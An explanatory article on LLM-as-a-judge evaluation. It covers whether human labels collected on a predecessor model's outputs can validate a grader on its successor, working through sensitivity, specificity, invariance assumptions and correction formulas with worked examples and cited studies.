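# Reusing old human labels to revalidate AI evaluations on new models

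## What has to be checked again when an evaluated model is replaced?

An AI evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, or how often it behaves in some unwanted way. A short script can score a multiple-choice test. Open-ended outputs such as medical advice, legal memos or research reports each need a judgment, and there are usually far more of them than people have time to read. Evaluators therefore often use a grader, an automated judge that passes or fails each output. The grader is usually a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) prompted with the criteria.

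Graders make mistakes, so a careful evaluator compares the grader with human judges before relying on it. That comparison uses outputs from the model that is current at the time. When a newer model (the successor) arrives, the same grader marks its outputs, but the human judgments are about the older model (the predecessor). The evaluator needs to know what they can still conclude about the successor from those judgments.

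### How people validate a grader

To check the grader, the evaluator draws a sample of outputs, and people mark each one correct or incorrect without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader marks the same outputs, and the evaluator counts how often the two agree.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models as graders on 2,458 items. Each item paired a long output (a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work) with a single yes-or-no requirement. Two groups of people labeled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. A grader's accuracy depended on the type of output as well as the model. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, scored 89.3 on research reports and 70.8 on coding records, on a scale where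 random guessing scores 50. Peng and colleagues advise validating graders in the setting where they will be used.

Most validations are smaller. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how language models invent facts about their users, one annotator checked 400 of the roughly 143,616 claims that the grader had marked, drawn from 12 models. The annotator saw neither the grader's label nor the model's name. The sample held 100 claims from each of the grader's four categories to guarantee enough cases of the rarer verdicts. Because the sample doesn't reflect how common each category is, anyone estimating error rates from it has to weight the categories by their true proportions. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, which needs only a modest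 labeled subset.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the pass rate

A pass-or-fail grader's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Human labels determine which outputs count as correct, after people have resolved any disagreements about them.

Suppose people labeled 1,000 of the predecessor's outputs and found 600 correct and 400 incorrect. The grader passes 540 of the 600 correct outputs, a sensitivity of 0.90, and rejects 320 of the 400 incorrect ones, a specificity of 0.80. It wrongly passes the other 80, so it passes 620 in total. Its raw pass rate is therefore 62%, slightly above the true 60%. The 95% margins of error are about 2.4 percentage points on sensitivity and 3.9 on specificity.

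Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the general relation as an equation:

pass rate = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

The first term counts the correct outputs that the grader passes, and the second counts the incorrect outputs that it passes. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and gives every model a score of 100%.

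Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for the grader that passes everything, 1 for a perfect grader, and 0.70 in the example. J matters because, if a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the gap between the pass rates it gives them equals the true gap multiplied by J (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*).

The replacement model has a true accuracy of 0.80, which the evaluator does not know. If the grader behaves exactly as it did before, the counts per 1,000 outputs are as follows.

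| | Predecessor | Successor, grader unchanged in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct outputs | 600 | 800 |
| Correct outputs that the grader passes | 540 | 720 |
| Incorrect outputs that the grader passes | 80 | 40 |
| Raw pass rate | 62% | 76% |
| Grader agrees with the human label | 86% | 88% |

The true improvement is 20 points, but the pass rate rises by only 14 (0.70 times 20) because it was 2 points too high for the predecessor and is 4 points too low for the successor. This grader's wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out only when two thirds of the outputs are correct. Below that level, wrong passes outnumber wrong rejections and the pass rate is too high, and the reverse happens above it.

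The last row shows how plain accuracy, the figure evaluators quote most readily, can mislead. It rises by two points although nothing about the grader has changed, because the successor produces more correct outputs and this grader is better at judging those. Collot and colleagues give a case where this distortion leads to choosing the wrong grader. In a set of 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of them safety violations, one grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless outputs, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The first grader has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but the second has the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the outputs are harmless.

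### Two things an evaluator may want to know

An evaluator may want to know how accurate the grader is on the successor's outputs. This matters whenever someone acts on individual verdicts, for instance to filter training data or raise an alarm. Or the evaluator may want to know the successor's true score, to compare the model with others or decide whether to release it. These two aims are easy to confuse because both are called "validating the evaluation".

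They are linked in one direction. To get the true score out of the grader's verdicts, the evaluator needs the grader's error rates on the successor. The equation above has one quantity that the evaluator can observe, the pass rate, and three that are hidden. A pass rate of 76% fits many combinations of them:

| Sensitivity on the successor | Specificity on the successor | True accuracy that yields a 76% pass rate |
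|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, the successor is no better than the predecessor. The whole 14-point rise comes from the grader passing more wrong answers, perhaps because the successor writes them more convincingly. Even a million grader verdicts would only measure the 76% pass rate more precisely, without ruling out any of the three rows. Only human labels, or an assumption in their place, can do that. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy.

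The evaluator can also skip the grader, have people label a random sample of the successor's outputs, and report the share that is correct. With 1,000 labels and a true accuracy of 0.80, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. The grader is worth using when that many labels cost too much, or when the evaluator wants scores for many small categories of task.

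### A new model, a new grader or a new standard

Three different events can make an old validation look out of date, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is a change of grader, such as a better language model or a rewritten grading prompt. The old outputs and their human labels still exist, so the evaluator can run the new grader on the same 1,000 outputs and compute its sensitivity and specificity without new labels. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) reused their labels this way in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark. They compared nine grader configurations against one set of 997 physician judgments and chose their main grader largely on the results. Scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851 on a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1.

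A change in the human standard does more damage. The outputs and the grader may be the same, but people now mean something different by "correct". In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada and colleagues graded identical responses under two sets of criteria, a machine translation of the original and a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese practice. Verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, which is the noise from running the grader twice. In one case about chest pain, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses met it. When the criterion required 119, the Japanese number, 48 of them did. Those are the grader's verdicts, but human labels made under the Brazilian criterion would be just as useless in Japan. People have to label again wherever the standard has changed, but they can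 keep the labels for criteria whose wording is the same.

When only the evaluated model is replaced, the standard, the grader and its prompt stay the same, and the old labels are still true of the old outputs. But nobody has labeled the new model's outputs, so the old labels alone don't establish how accurately the grader marks them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes between rerunning a new grader on an existing labeled set, which practitioner guides already recommend, and applying a grader's error rates from one evaluated model to another. The second practice is sound only if the grader treats both models' outputs alike, which Fiedler found was not always the case.

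The same problem can arise within a single study, when a grader scores kinds of models whose responses people didn't label. In *JHealthBench-L*, physicians judged responses from existing commercial models. The grader then scored 18 models, 13 of which were open-weight, Japanese-adapted or medically adapted systems that may well write differently. Collot and colleagues ask for more, arguing that a good labeled set has to include responses from several models because a grader's biases can be specific to one of them.

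The three events often coincide. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, announced that it had added a grading prompt to one of its tests and corrected errors in the answer keys. In the same announcement, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its overall index. An evaluator in that position can examine the changes one at a time. Regrading the predecessor's stored outputs with the new prompt and corrected keys shows how much of any change in score comes from the grading. Regrading cannot establish whether the grader is equally accurate on the successor.

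### Why evaluators want to keep old labels

Leading AI models are overtaken quickly. According to a 2026 data insight from Epoch AI, a research institute, GPT-4 led the institute's index of general capability for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. The index also covers all developers, so a team that follows a single company's models will face fewer replacements. Even so, a validation that takes a few months could easily describe a model that has already been overtaken.

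Labels are also expensive when the work needs experts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practicing lawyers on just 30 legal tasks. It valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment, though this figure is imputed because much of the work was unpaid. Time can be a tighter limit than money. Peng and colleagues report about 500 person-hours for their 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes per item, including double labeling. At that rate, the 1,000 labels in the running example would take one person about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and the evaluator would have to repeat that work for each new model.

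In this section, old labels are human judgments of the predecessor's outputs, and fresh labels are any new ones collected on the successor's outputs. The evaluator has three options.

- **Reuse.** Keep the old sensitivity and specificity and apply them to the successor. This costs nothing, and in the running example it gives exactly the right answer if the grader behaves as before. If the bottom row of the second table is the truth, it reports an accuracy of 0.80 for a model whose accuracy is 0.60.
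- **Relabel.** Set the old labels aside and validate the grader again from scratch. This needs no assumption about how the two models compare, but it brings back the full cost.
- **Combine.** Collect a small number of fresh labels and use them together with the old ones, either to test whether the old error rates still hold or to correct them.

Combining old and new labels is attractive because a small fresh sample gives an imprecise estimate on its own. Out of 100 random outputs from the successor, about 80 will be correct and 20 incorrect, so the new estimate of specificity rests on about 20 cases and has a margin of error of around 18 points. The old labels supply 400 incorrect outputs, but these come from the old model. Fiedler points out that an evaluator needs labels from each model to judge whether sharing error rates between them is justified, so checking that reuse is safe takes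 up part of the labeling effort it saves.

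## Are graders less accurate on the outputs of newer models?

Graders are often less accurate on the outputs of newer models, mainly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The loss in accuracy varies with the task and ranges from a fraction of a point to about six points in controlled experiments. One audit found no difference between vendors. Most of the studies compare weak models with strong ones instead of following one line of models through its releases, so they only approximate what happens when a new model replaces its predecessor.

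### Weak and strong outputs

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated the arrival of better models. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each of nine open models and grouped the models by accuracy. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, four weak models (including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) got 17% to 26% right, and five strong ones (including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B) got 42% to 50%. The strong models were generally newer or larger.

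The researchers then trained three open models as graders, some on weak models' answers and some on strong models' answers. Each grader saw a question with two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it picked correctly in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Each test used about 2,500 pairs on questions that the grader had not seen in training, and the questions were the same for weak and strong models' answers.

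In this study, future-proofing is the change in accuracy when a grader trained on weak outputs judges strong ones. Backward compatibility is the accuracy of a grader trained on strong outputs when it judges weak ones, minus the accuracy of a grader trained on weak outputs when it judges the same outputs. The table gives the range of each measure across graders, in percentage points.

| | Olympiad mathematics | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 fields) |
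|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −0.9 to −6.2 | −0.1 to −1.8 |
| Same move from weak to strong outputs, for models with no training as graders | −2.7 to −4.7 | −1.3 to −1.4 |
| Backward compatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |

All 15 weak-trained graders did worse on strong outputs. With 2,500 pairs per test, a single drop of less than about three points could be due to chance, and the 15 results are not independent because the graders shared test questions. The second row matters most to an evaluator who simply prompts a language model to grade. Those graders also lost accuracy, even though they had no old training data that could become outdated.

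However, graders can do well on strong outputs. Of the nine mathematics graders trained on strong outputs, eight were more accurate on strong outputs than on weak ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Changing the questions sometimes reduced accuracy more than changing the model did. One of the largest graders was 81.3% accurate on familiar questions but 71.1% accurate on new ones, with strong models answering both. An evaluator who updates the test set along with the model may therefore lose grading accuracy from both changes, at least with a fine-tuned grader.

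Every pair held one correct and one incorrect answer, so the drop in grader accuracy cannot come from strong models being right more often. But a grader that chooses between two answers has no sensitivity or specificity in the sense used here, so an evaluator cannot use the study to predict whether sensitivity or specificity would fall.

### Mistakes that the grader and the model share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler kind of grader, a model that answers each multiple-choice question itself and marks any matching answer correct. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and took the most accurate model from each company as a grader. Each grader scored models weaker than itself too high and stronger models too low.

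If the grader and the model give the same wrong answer, the grader passes it. If the model gives a correct answer and the grader's own answer is different, the grader rejects it. A weak model makes many mistakes that the grader might share and gives few correct answers that the grader would get wrong, so its score comes out too high. A strong model has more correct answers rejected than wrong answers passed, so its score comes out too low.

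Models often give the same wrong answer. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Shared errors lower a grader's specificity. Suppose a grader also gets wrong half of the questions that a model gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the grader passes 30% of the model's mistakes, so its specificity is 0.70. If they picked wrong answers at random, its specificity would be 0.83.

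Kim and colleagues also found that the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a grader will have lower specificity on a stronger successor, because it will make a larger share of the successor's remaining mistakes itself.

In an extreme case, this kind of grading reverses a ranking. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for questions with two possible answers, provided that every model under evaluation is right wherever the grader is right, and possibly on other questions too. Suppose the grader gets the first three of five yes-or-no questions right and the last two wrong.

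| | Questions the model gets right | True score | Questions where it matches the grader | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% |
| Model C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |

When a model corrects a mistake it shared with the grader, the score the grader gives it drops by one point. In general, that score equals the grader's own accuracy plus the model's error rate, so it falls exactly as fast as the model's true score rises.

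Real graders rarely meet these conditions fully. With four options instead of two, a model and a grader can both be wrong and still disagree. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), to grade the ten best models on that test. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. A grader that reads a model's reasoning may also recognize a correct answer it would not have found itself. The proposition is best read as a warning about graders that rely on their own answers.

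### A changed mix can look like a changed grader

Evaluators usually report how often the grader agrees with human labels. That number depends on the evaluated model as well as the grader, as Dorner and colleagues' formula makes clear:

agreement = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × specificity

This is why agreement in the running example rises from 0.86 to 0.88 as the share of correct outputs grows, even though the grader stays the same.

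The opposite can happen to a grader that is better at spotting incorrect outputs than at recognizing correct ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, 72% of which people considered correct. The grader passed 85% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones (its specificity), so it agreed with people on 88.3% of answers overall. If a successor got 90% of the questions right and the grader's error rates stayed the same, agreement would fall to about 86%. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the grader had deteriorated.

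Constant agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose the grader in the running example keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 on the successor but its specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.70. Agreement is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86, the same as for the predecessor. In the five-question example, the grader's verdict is right on three of the five questions for every model, yet its sensitivity falls from 1.00 on model A to 0.75 on model B and 0.60 on model C.

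This also limits what we can conclude from Kim and colleagues' main finding, because a grader with fixed error rates can score a weak model too high and a strong one too low, as in the running example. Fixed error rates don't as easily explain their finding that graders inflated the scores of models from their own company more than those of other models. Two models with the same true accuracy produce the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs, so a grader can only inflate one model's score more than the other's if its error rates differ between them.

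Reporting sensitivity and specificity instead of agreement avoids this confusion, but specificity can also change if the mix of easy and hard questions among the incorrect outputs changes. Suppose half of the predecessor's 400 incorrect outputs are on easy questions, where the grader catches 90% of mistakes, and half are on hard ones, where it catches 70%. Its specificity is 0.80. The successor makes 200 mistakes, 40 on easy questions and 160 on hard ones. The grader catches the same share of mistakes as before on each type of question, but its specificity falls to 0.74. The old figure would be wrong for the successor whatever caused the drop, but the cause matters for the remedy, because an evaluator can measure a change in question difficulty and adjust for it.

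### Direct measurements of sensitivity and specificity

Studies that measure the two error rates separately support Fiedler's warning that a grader may not treat two models alike. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check solutions from generators of differing ability. It measured specificity only on problems where every generator had produced at least one incorrect solution, so that all generators were compared on the same problems. Specificity fell as the generators improved, meaning that the checkers caught a smaller share of the stronger generators' mistakes, while sensitivity rose toward 1.

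The study suggests that specificity falls because strong generators make fewer surface errors. Weak generators often contradict themselves, and a grader can reject such a solution without solving the problem. A strong generator may instead miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which produces a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. In the running example, this would move the successor towards the scenario in which specificity falls to 0.60 or 0.45 and much of the apparent improvement is false.

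*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern for specificity on difficult open-ended mathematics, where graders judged each step of a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded solutions by all three models, and all three caught a larger share of the errors in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Sensitivity did not consistently rise with the strength of the model, however, as Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of correct steps in its own solutions and only 85.1% in GPT-5's. Some of that gap may come from Gemini favoring its own writing style.

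Sensitivity could therefore rise or fall on a successor's outputs, while specificity fell in both studies. If a grader passes more of the successor's wrong answers and also rejects more of its correct ones, the two errors can partly offset each other, so the pass rate may look plausible even though individual verdicts have become less reliable.

Outside mathematics the evidence is less direct. *BenGER* (2026) tested a grader based on GPT-5.4-mini on legal reasoning under German law. The grader's scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human scores at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. The grader also passed the test by Calderon, Reichart and Dror on human-written solutions but failed it on model-written ones, with the expert who had created the tasks as the human annotator. A correlation can fall simply because the solutions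 are closer together in quality, so the drop may overstate how much worse the grader is on model-written solutions. Still, validating it on student-style solutions would have made it look more reliable on AI outputs than it is.

The closest thing to a measurement across model generations comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and an automated grader checks solutions by running each project's tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes to decide whether they would accept them. To allow for noise in these decisions, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of those, and METR reports the AI results relative to that baseline.

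The comparison covered five models over time. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 points below the test score. The models also improved 9.6 points a year more slowly when measured by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests. METR considers the gap statistically significant but the evidence for the difference in trend weaker.

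If that trend is real, fixed error rates cannot explain it. With fixed error rates, the pass rate would change by J times the true change, so the test score should improve no faster than the true score. METR found it improving faster. One explanation is that the tests pass a growing share of the code changes that maintainers would reject. Another is that the maintainers' inconsistent decisions flatten their own trend, and the 68% baseline may only partly correct for this. The maintainers also considered code quality, which the tests don't check, though The Decoder notes that many rejections were for basic functional errors.

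None of these studies follows a safety or refusal grader from one generation of models to the next. Even if such a grader's error rates stay the same, a change in how often models misbehave can distort the trend. In an example from Collot and colleagues, a grader caught 76% of safety violations and cleared 85% of harmless outputs. If a successor model reduces violations from 8.3% to 2% of outputs, the share that this grader flags falls only from 20% to 16%. Most of the remaining flags are false alarms, and an evaluator who looked only at the flag rate would miss most of the improvement.

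### A grader whose error stayed the same

Some graders appear to treat different models alike. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) audited four language models, each from a different company, that were used to recommend films, toys or local businesses. The models sometimes recommend items that don't exist in the catalog. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommended title with eight catalog entries and decided whether any of them was the same item.

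Ravikumar compared the grader with 201 human judgments. The grader's net bias, the share of items it placed in the catalog minus the share the human annotator placed there, was −0.041 on recommendations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself and −0.039 on those from the other three models. A grader that favored its own company's model would have shown a larger difference. But the comparison is small. On the toy catalog alone, the biases were −0.071 and 0.000, and one of the two groups had only 14 items. Ravikumar says neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

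The grader can also have the same net bias on two models but different error rates. Across all 201 items, it wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 16. These errors partly cancel, leaving a bias of only −0.040. If the grader made twice as many errors of each kind on one model, the bias would grow only to −0.080. Net bias also depends on how many items are truly in the catalog, so it can be the same for two models even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ.

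The grader's share of wrong verdicts did vary with the type of item. It was 2.3% for films, 7.5% for businesses and 21.8% for toys, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. In this audit, the type of item mattered much more than the model that produced the recommendation. The four models were all in use at the same time, so the result is about differences between vendors. It can't rule out a change in the grader's error between a model and its successor, but it shows that changing the model doesn't always visibly change that error.

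### When accuracy is more likely to hold

Unlike in most open-ended evaluations, the grader in the recommendation audit could look up the answer. Reference answers reduce the risk of shared mistakes, because the grader doesn't have to supply the answer itself. In *Beyond Case Law*, where each question came with an official answer, the grader wrongly passed only 0.9% of all outputs. It wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because the answer was right but less specific than the reference. Wrong rejections could become more common with a successor that writes shorter or less explicit answers, even if it is right more often. The validation covers only GPT-4o's answers, so it can't show whether that happens.

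Tests of computer code are another way to make a task checkable, and they don't become more lenient because a program looks convincing. But they can be wrong in both directions. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* shows that tests written for one particular fix can also reject a different fix that works. A new model that solves problems in unfamiliar ways may run into this more often than its predecessor. A fixed test suite therefore keeps the grading procedure the same, but its sensitivity and specificity can still change.

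A grader that is clearly stronger than the evaluated model also has an advantage. In *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the two best graders, GPT-5's sensitivity varied less from model to model than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. The advantage shrinks as the evaluated model improves and the grader stays the same. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader no more accurate than the evaluated model can save at most half of the human labels. However, a weaker grader may still do well where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

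Graders may be less reliable when the answers they compare are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked graders to compare pairs of answers in both orders. One set of answers came from six models of very different ability, and the other came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Graders were about 200% more inconsistent on the second set, where the answers were closer in quality. A consistent grader can still be wrong, but one that reverses its verdict when the order changes must be wrong at least once if one answer is better. Validating a grader on comparisons between a strong model and a weak one therefore doesn't show that it will be as reliable when comparing two strong models.

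Replacing the grader with a newer one doesn't always help, but the evaluator can check whether it does on the old labeled outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as graders and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. Their accuracy on the pairwise comparisons differed by at most 2.2 points. With another model, Qwen3, accuracy on one test rose from 46.3% with 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% with 4 billion, but further increases in size brought smaller gains.

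A second grader may also miss the errors that the first one misses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several graders on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. One was Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. The others included recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Agreement between two graders on a newer model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

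## Which relationships must stay the same for old labels to remain usable?

Old labels can replace fresh ones only if some relationship between outputs, verdicts and human labels is the same for the predecessor and the successor. Assuming that a particular relationship stays the same is called an invariance assumption. Evaluators can choose among at least five such assumptions, and each leads to a different way of estimating the successor's score. The choice matters because several of them contradict each other when the successor is more accurate than the predecessor.

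### Five possible assumptions

In this section, Y is the human label (1 for a correct output, 0 for an incorrect one) and G is the grader's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection). X is the set of output features the evaluator has measured, such as length, format or task type. P is a probability and E is an average.

| Invariance assumption | What is the same for both models | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
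| Fixed error rates | How often the grader passes correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones | P(G given Y) |
| Fixed predictive values | How often a passed output is correct, and how often a rejected output is correct | P(Y given G) |
| Fixed average difference | The human label minus the verdict, averaged over all outputs | E(Y − G) |
| Fixed labels given features | How often outputs with the same measured features are correct | P(Y given X) |
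| Fixed error rates within groups | How often the grader passes correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, among outputs with the same features | P(G given Y and X) |

Fixed error rates are a form of label shift in which the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same even if the successor is right more or less often. Statisticians usually define label shift more strictly. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) allows the share of each label to change, but assumes that the features of items with a given label follow the same distribution as before. For a language model, this would mean that the successor's correct answers read like the predecessor's correct answers, and its incorrect answers like the predecessor's incorrect ones, which is implausible for a new model. The evaluator only needs the grader to be as likely as before to pass a correct answer and to fail an incorrect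 one, even if the answers read differently.

Reusing old labels under label shift has two practical conditions. First, every label that occurs in the new data must also occur in the old data. If the old model made no mistakes, for example, its labels can't be used to estimate the grader's specificity. Second, the grader's verdicts must carry some information about the labels, which for a pass-or-fail grader means that J is not zero. The verdicts don't have to be accurate, because the method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) works even with a biased predictor, as long as it meets the second condition.

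Covariate shift assumes that the relationship between features and labels stays fixed. The successor's outputs may have a different mix of features, but outputs with the same features are correct equally often for both models. If the only feature is the grader's verdict, this is the same as assuming fixed predictive values. If the features are the entire question and answer, the assumption is true almost by definition, because the same answer to the same question deserves the same label whichever model wrote it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the general point that covariate shift holds whenever the features fully determine the label. But the predecessor will have written hardly any of the successor's exact answers, so an evaluator who uses the full text can reuse almost no old labels. The features must be coarse enough for the two models' outputs to overlap and detailed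 enough for the assumption to be believable.

### Why the assumptions conflict

Bayes' rule connects the grader's error rates to its predictive values. It is easiest to see with odds, the number of correct outputs for each incorrect one:

odds that a passed output is correct = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) × odds that any output is correct

In the running example, the first part is 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. The predecessor has 600 correct outputs and 400 incorrect ones, which gives odds of 1.5. A passed output therefore has odds of 6.75, or an 87% chance of being correct. The successor has odds of 4. If the error rates stay the same, its passed outputs have odds of 18, or a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that a rejected output is correct also rises, from 16% to 33%.

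If the grader's error rates stay fixed and the model's accuracy changes, the predictive values must change too, unless the grader is always right or always wrong. Lee and colleagues use the same argument to explain why some common corrections fail. Whatever the model's accuracy, a passed output is certain to be correct if the grader is always right, and certain to be incorrect if it is always wrong. The predictive values still change for a grader that carries no information, because its passed outputs are as likely to be correct as any others, and that likelihood changes with the model's accuracy.

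The average difference also changes. It equals the share of outputs that the grader wrongly rejects minus the share that it wrongly passes, which is 6% minus 8%, or −0.02, for the predecessor and 8% minus 4%, or +0.04, for the successor. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) makes the general point that equal error rates don't produce equal bias in a comparison when the true rates differ. The similar net biases in the recommendation audit are evidence for a fixed average difference, not for fixed error rates.

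### Four estimates from the same old labels

Each assumption justifies one way of estimating the successor's accuracy. The first five rows below follow a comparison by Lee and colleagues, and the last two cover the assumptions that involve features. "Old" quantities come from the predecessor's labeled outputs, and "new" quantities come from the grader's verdicts on the successor.

| Estimator | Formula | What must hold | Running example (truth: 0.80) |
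|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | New pass rate | Wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out | 0.76 |
| Old labels alone | Old accuracy | Accuracy has not changed | 0.60 |
| Difference correction | New pass rate + old average of (label − verdict) | Fixed average difference | 0.74 |
| Predictive-value correction | New pass rate × old share of passes that are correct + new rejection rate × old share of rejections that are correct | Fixed predictive values | 0.70 |
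| Error-rate correction | (New pass rate + old specificity − 1) ÷ old J | Fixed error rates | 0.80 |
| Reweighting | Average of old labels, each multiplied by its importance weight | Fixed labels given features | Depends on the features |
| Grouped error-rate correction | Error-rate correction in each group, averaged by the successor's share of outputs in the group | Fixed error rates within groups | Depends on the groups |

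An importance weight is the probability of an output's features under the successor model divided by their probability under the predecessor. A later section explains how to estimate it.

The example assumes the grader has the same error rates on both models, so the error-rate correction necessarily gives the true pass rate: (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.80. The raw pass rate is again 4 points too low because wrong rejections outnumber wrong passes.

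The difference correction is even further off than the raw pass rate. The grader was 2 points too generous to the predecessor, so the evaluator subtracts 2 points. But the same grader is 4 points too harsh on the successor, so the evaluator should have added 4. The error comes from using the predecessor's labels; the formula itself is sound. It is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) derives it for labeled and unlabeled data from the same distribution. If people labeled a random sample of the successor's outputs, the average difference would be near +0.04 and the estimate near 0.80.

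The predictive-value correction gives each passed output an 87% chance of being correct and each rejected output a 16% chance. On the successor, the true chances are 95% and 33%. Because both old figures are too low, the estimate of 0.70 reflects only half of the improvement.

All three corrections start from the old accuracy and add a multiple of the change in the pass rate, here 14 points. The difference correction multiplies the change by 1, the predictive-value correction by 0.71, and the error-rate correction by 1 ÷ J, or 1.43. Fiedler proves that under fixed error rates 1 ÷ J is the only multiplier that gives an unbiased estimate, so PPI with borrowed labels has to become the error-rate correction. PPI++, a popular refinement of PPI, instead sets the multiplier to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the old labels in the running example, the multiplier would be 0.71 and the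 result would again be 0.70.

Both wrong corrections pull the estimate toward the predecessor's score. A perfect successor would have a pass rate of 90%, but the corrections would put its accuracy at only 0.88 and 0.80. The predictive-value correction can never give a model more than 0.87, because 87% of the predecessor's passed outputs were correct. If the successor were worse than the predecessor, both corrections would understate the decline.

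Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation. They kept the true accuracy of the evaluated outputs at 0.50 and varied the accuracy of the labeled set from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased throughout. With their grader's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70, the difference correction would be off by 10 percentage points at either end of that range. Because the simulation held the grader's error rates fixed, it checks the algebra but can't establish that real graders' error rates stay fixed.

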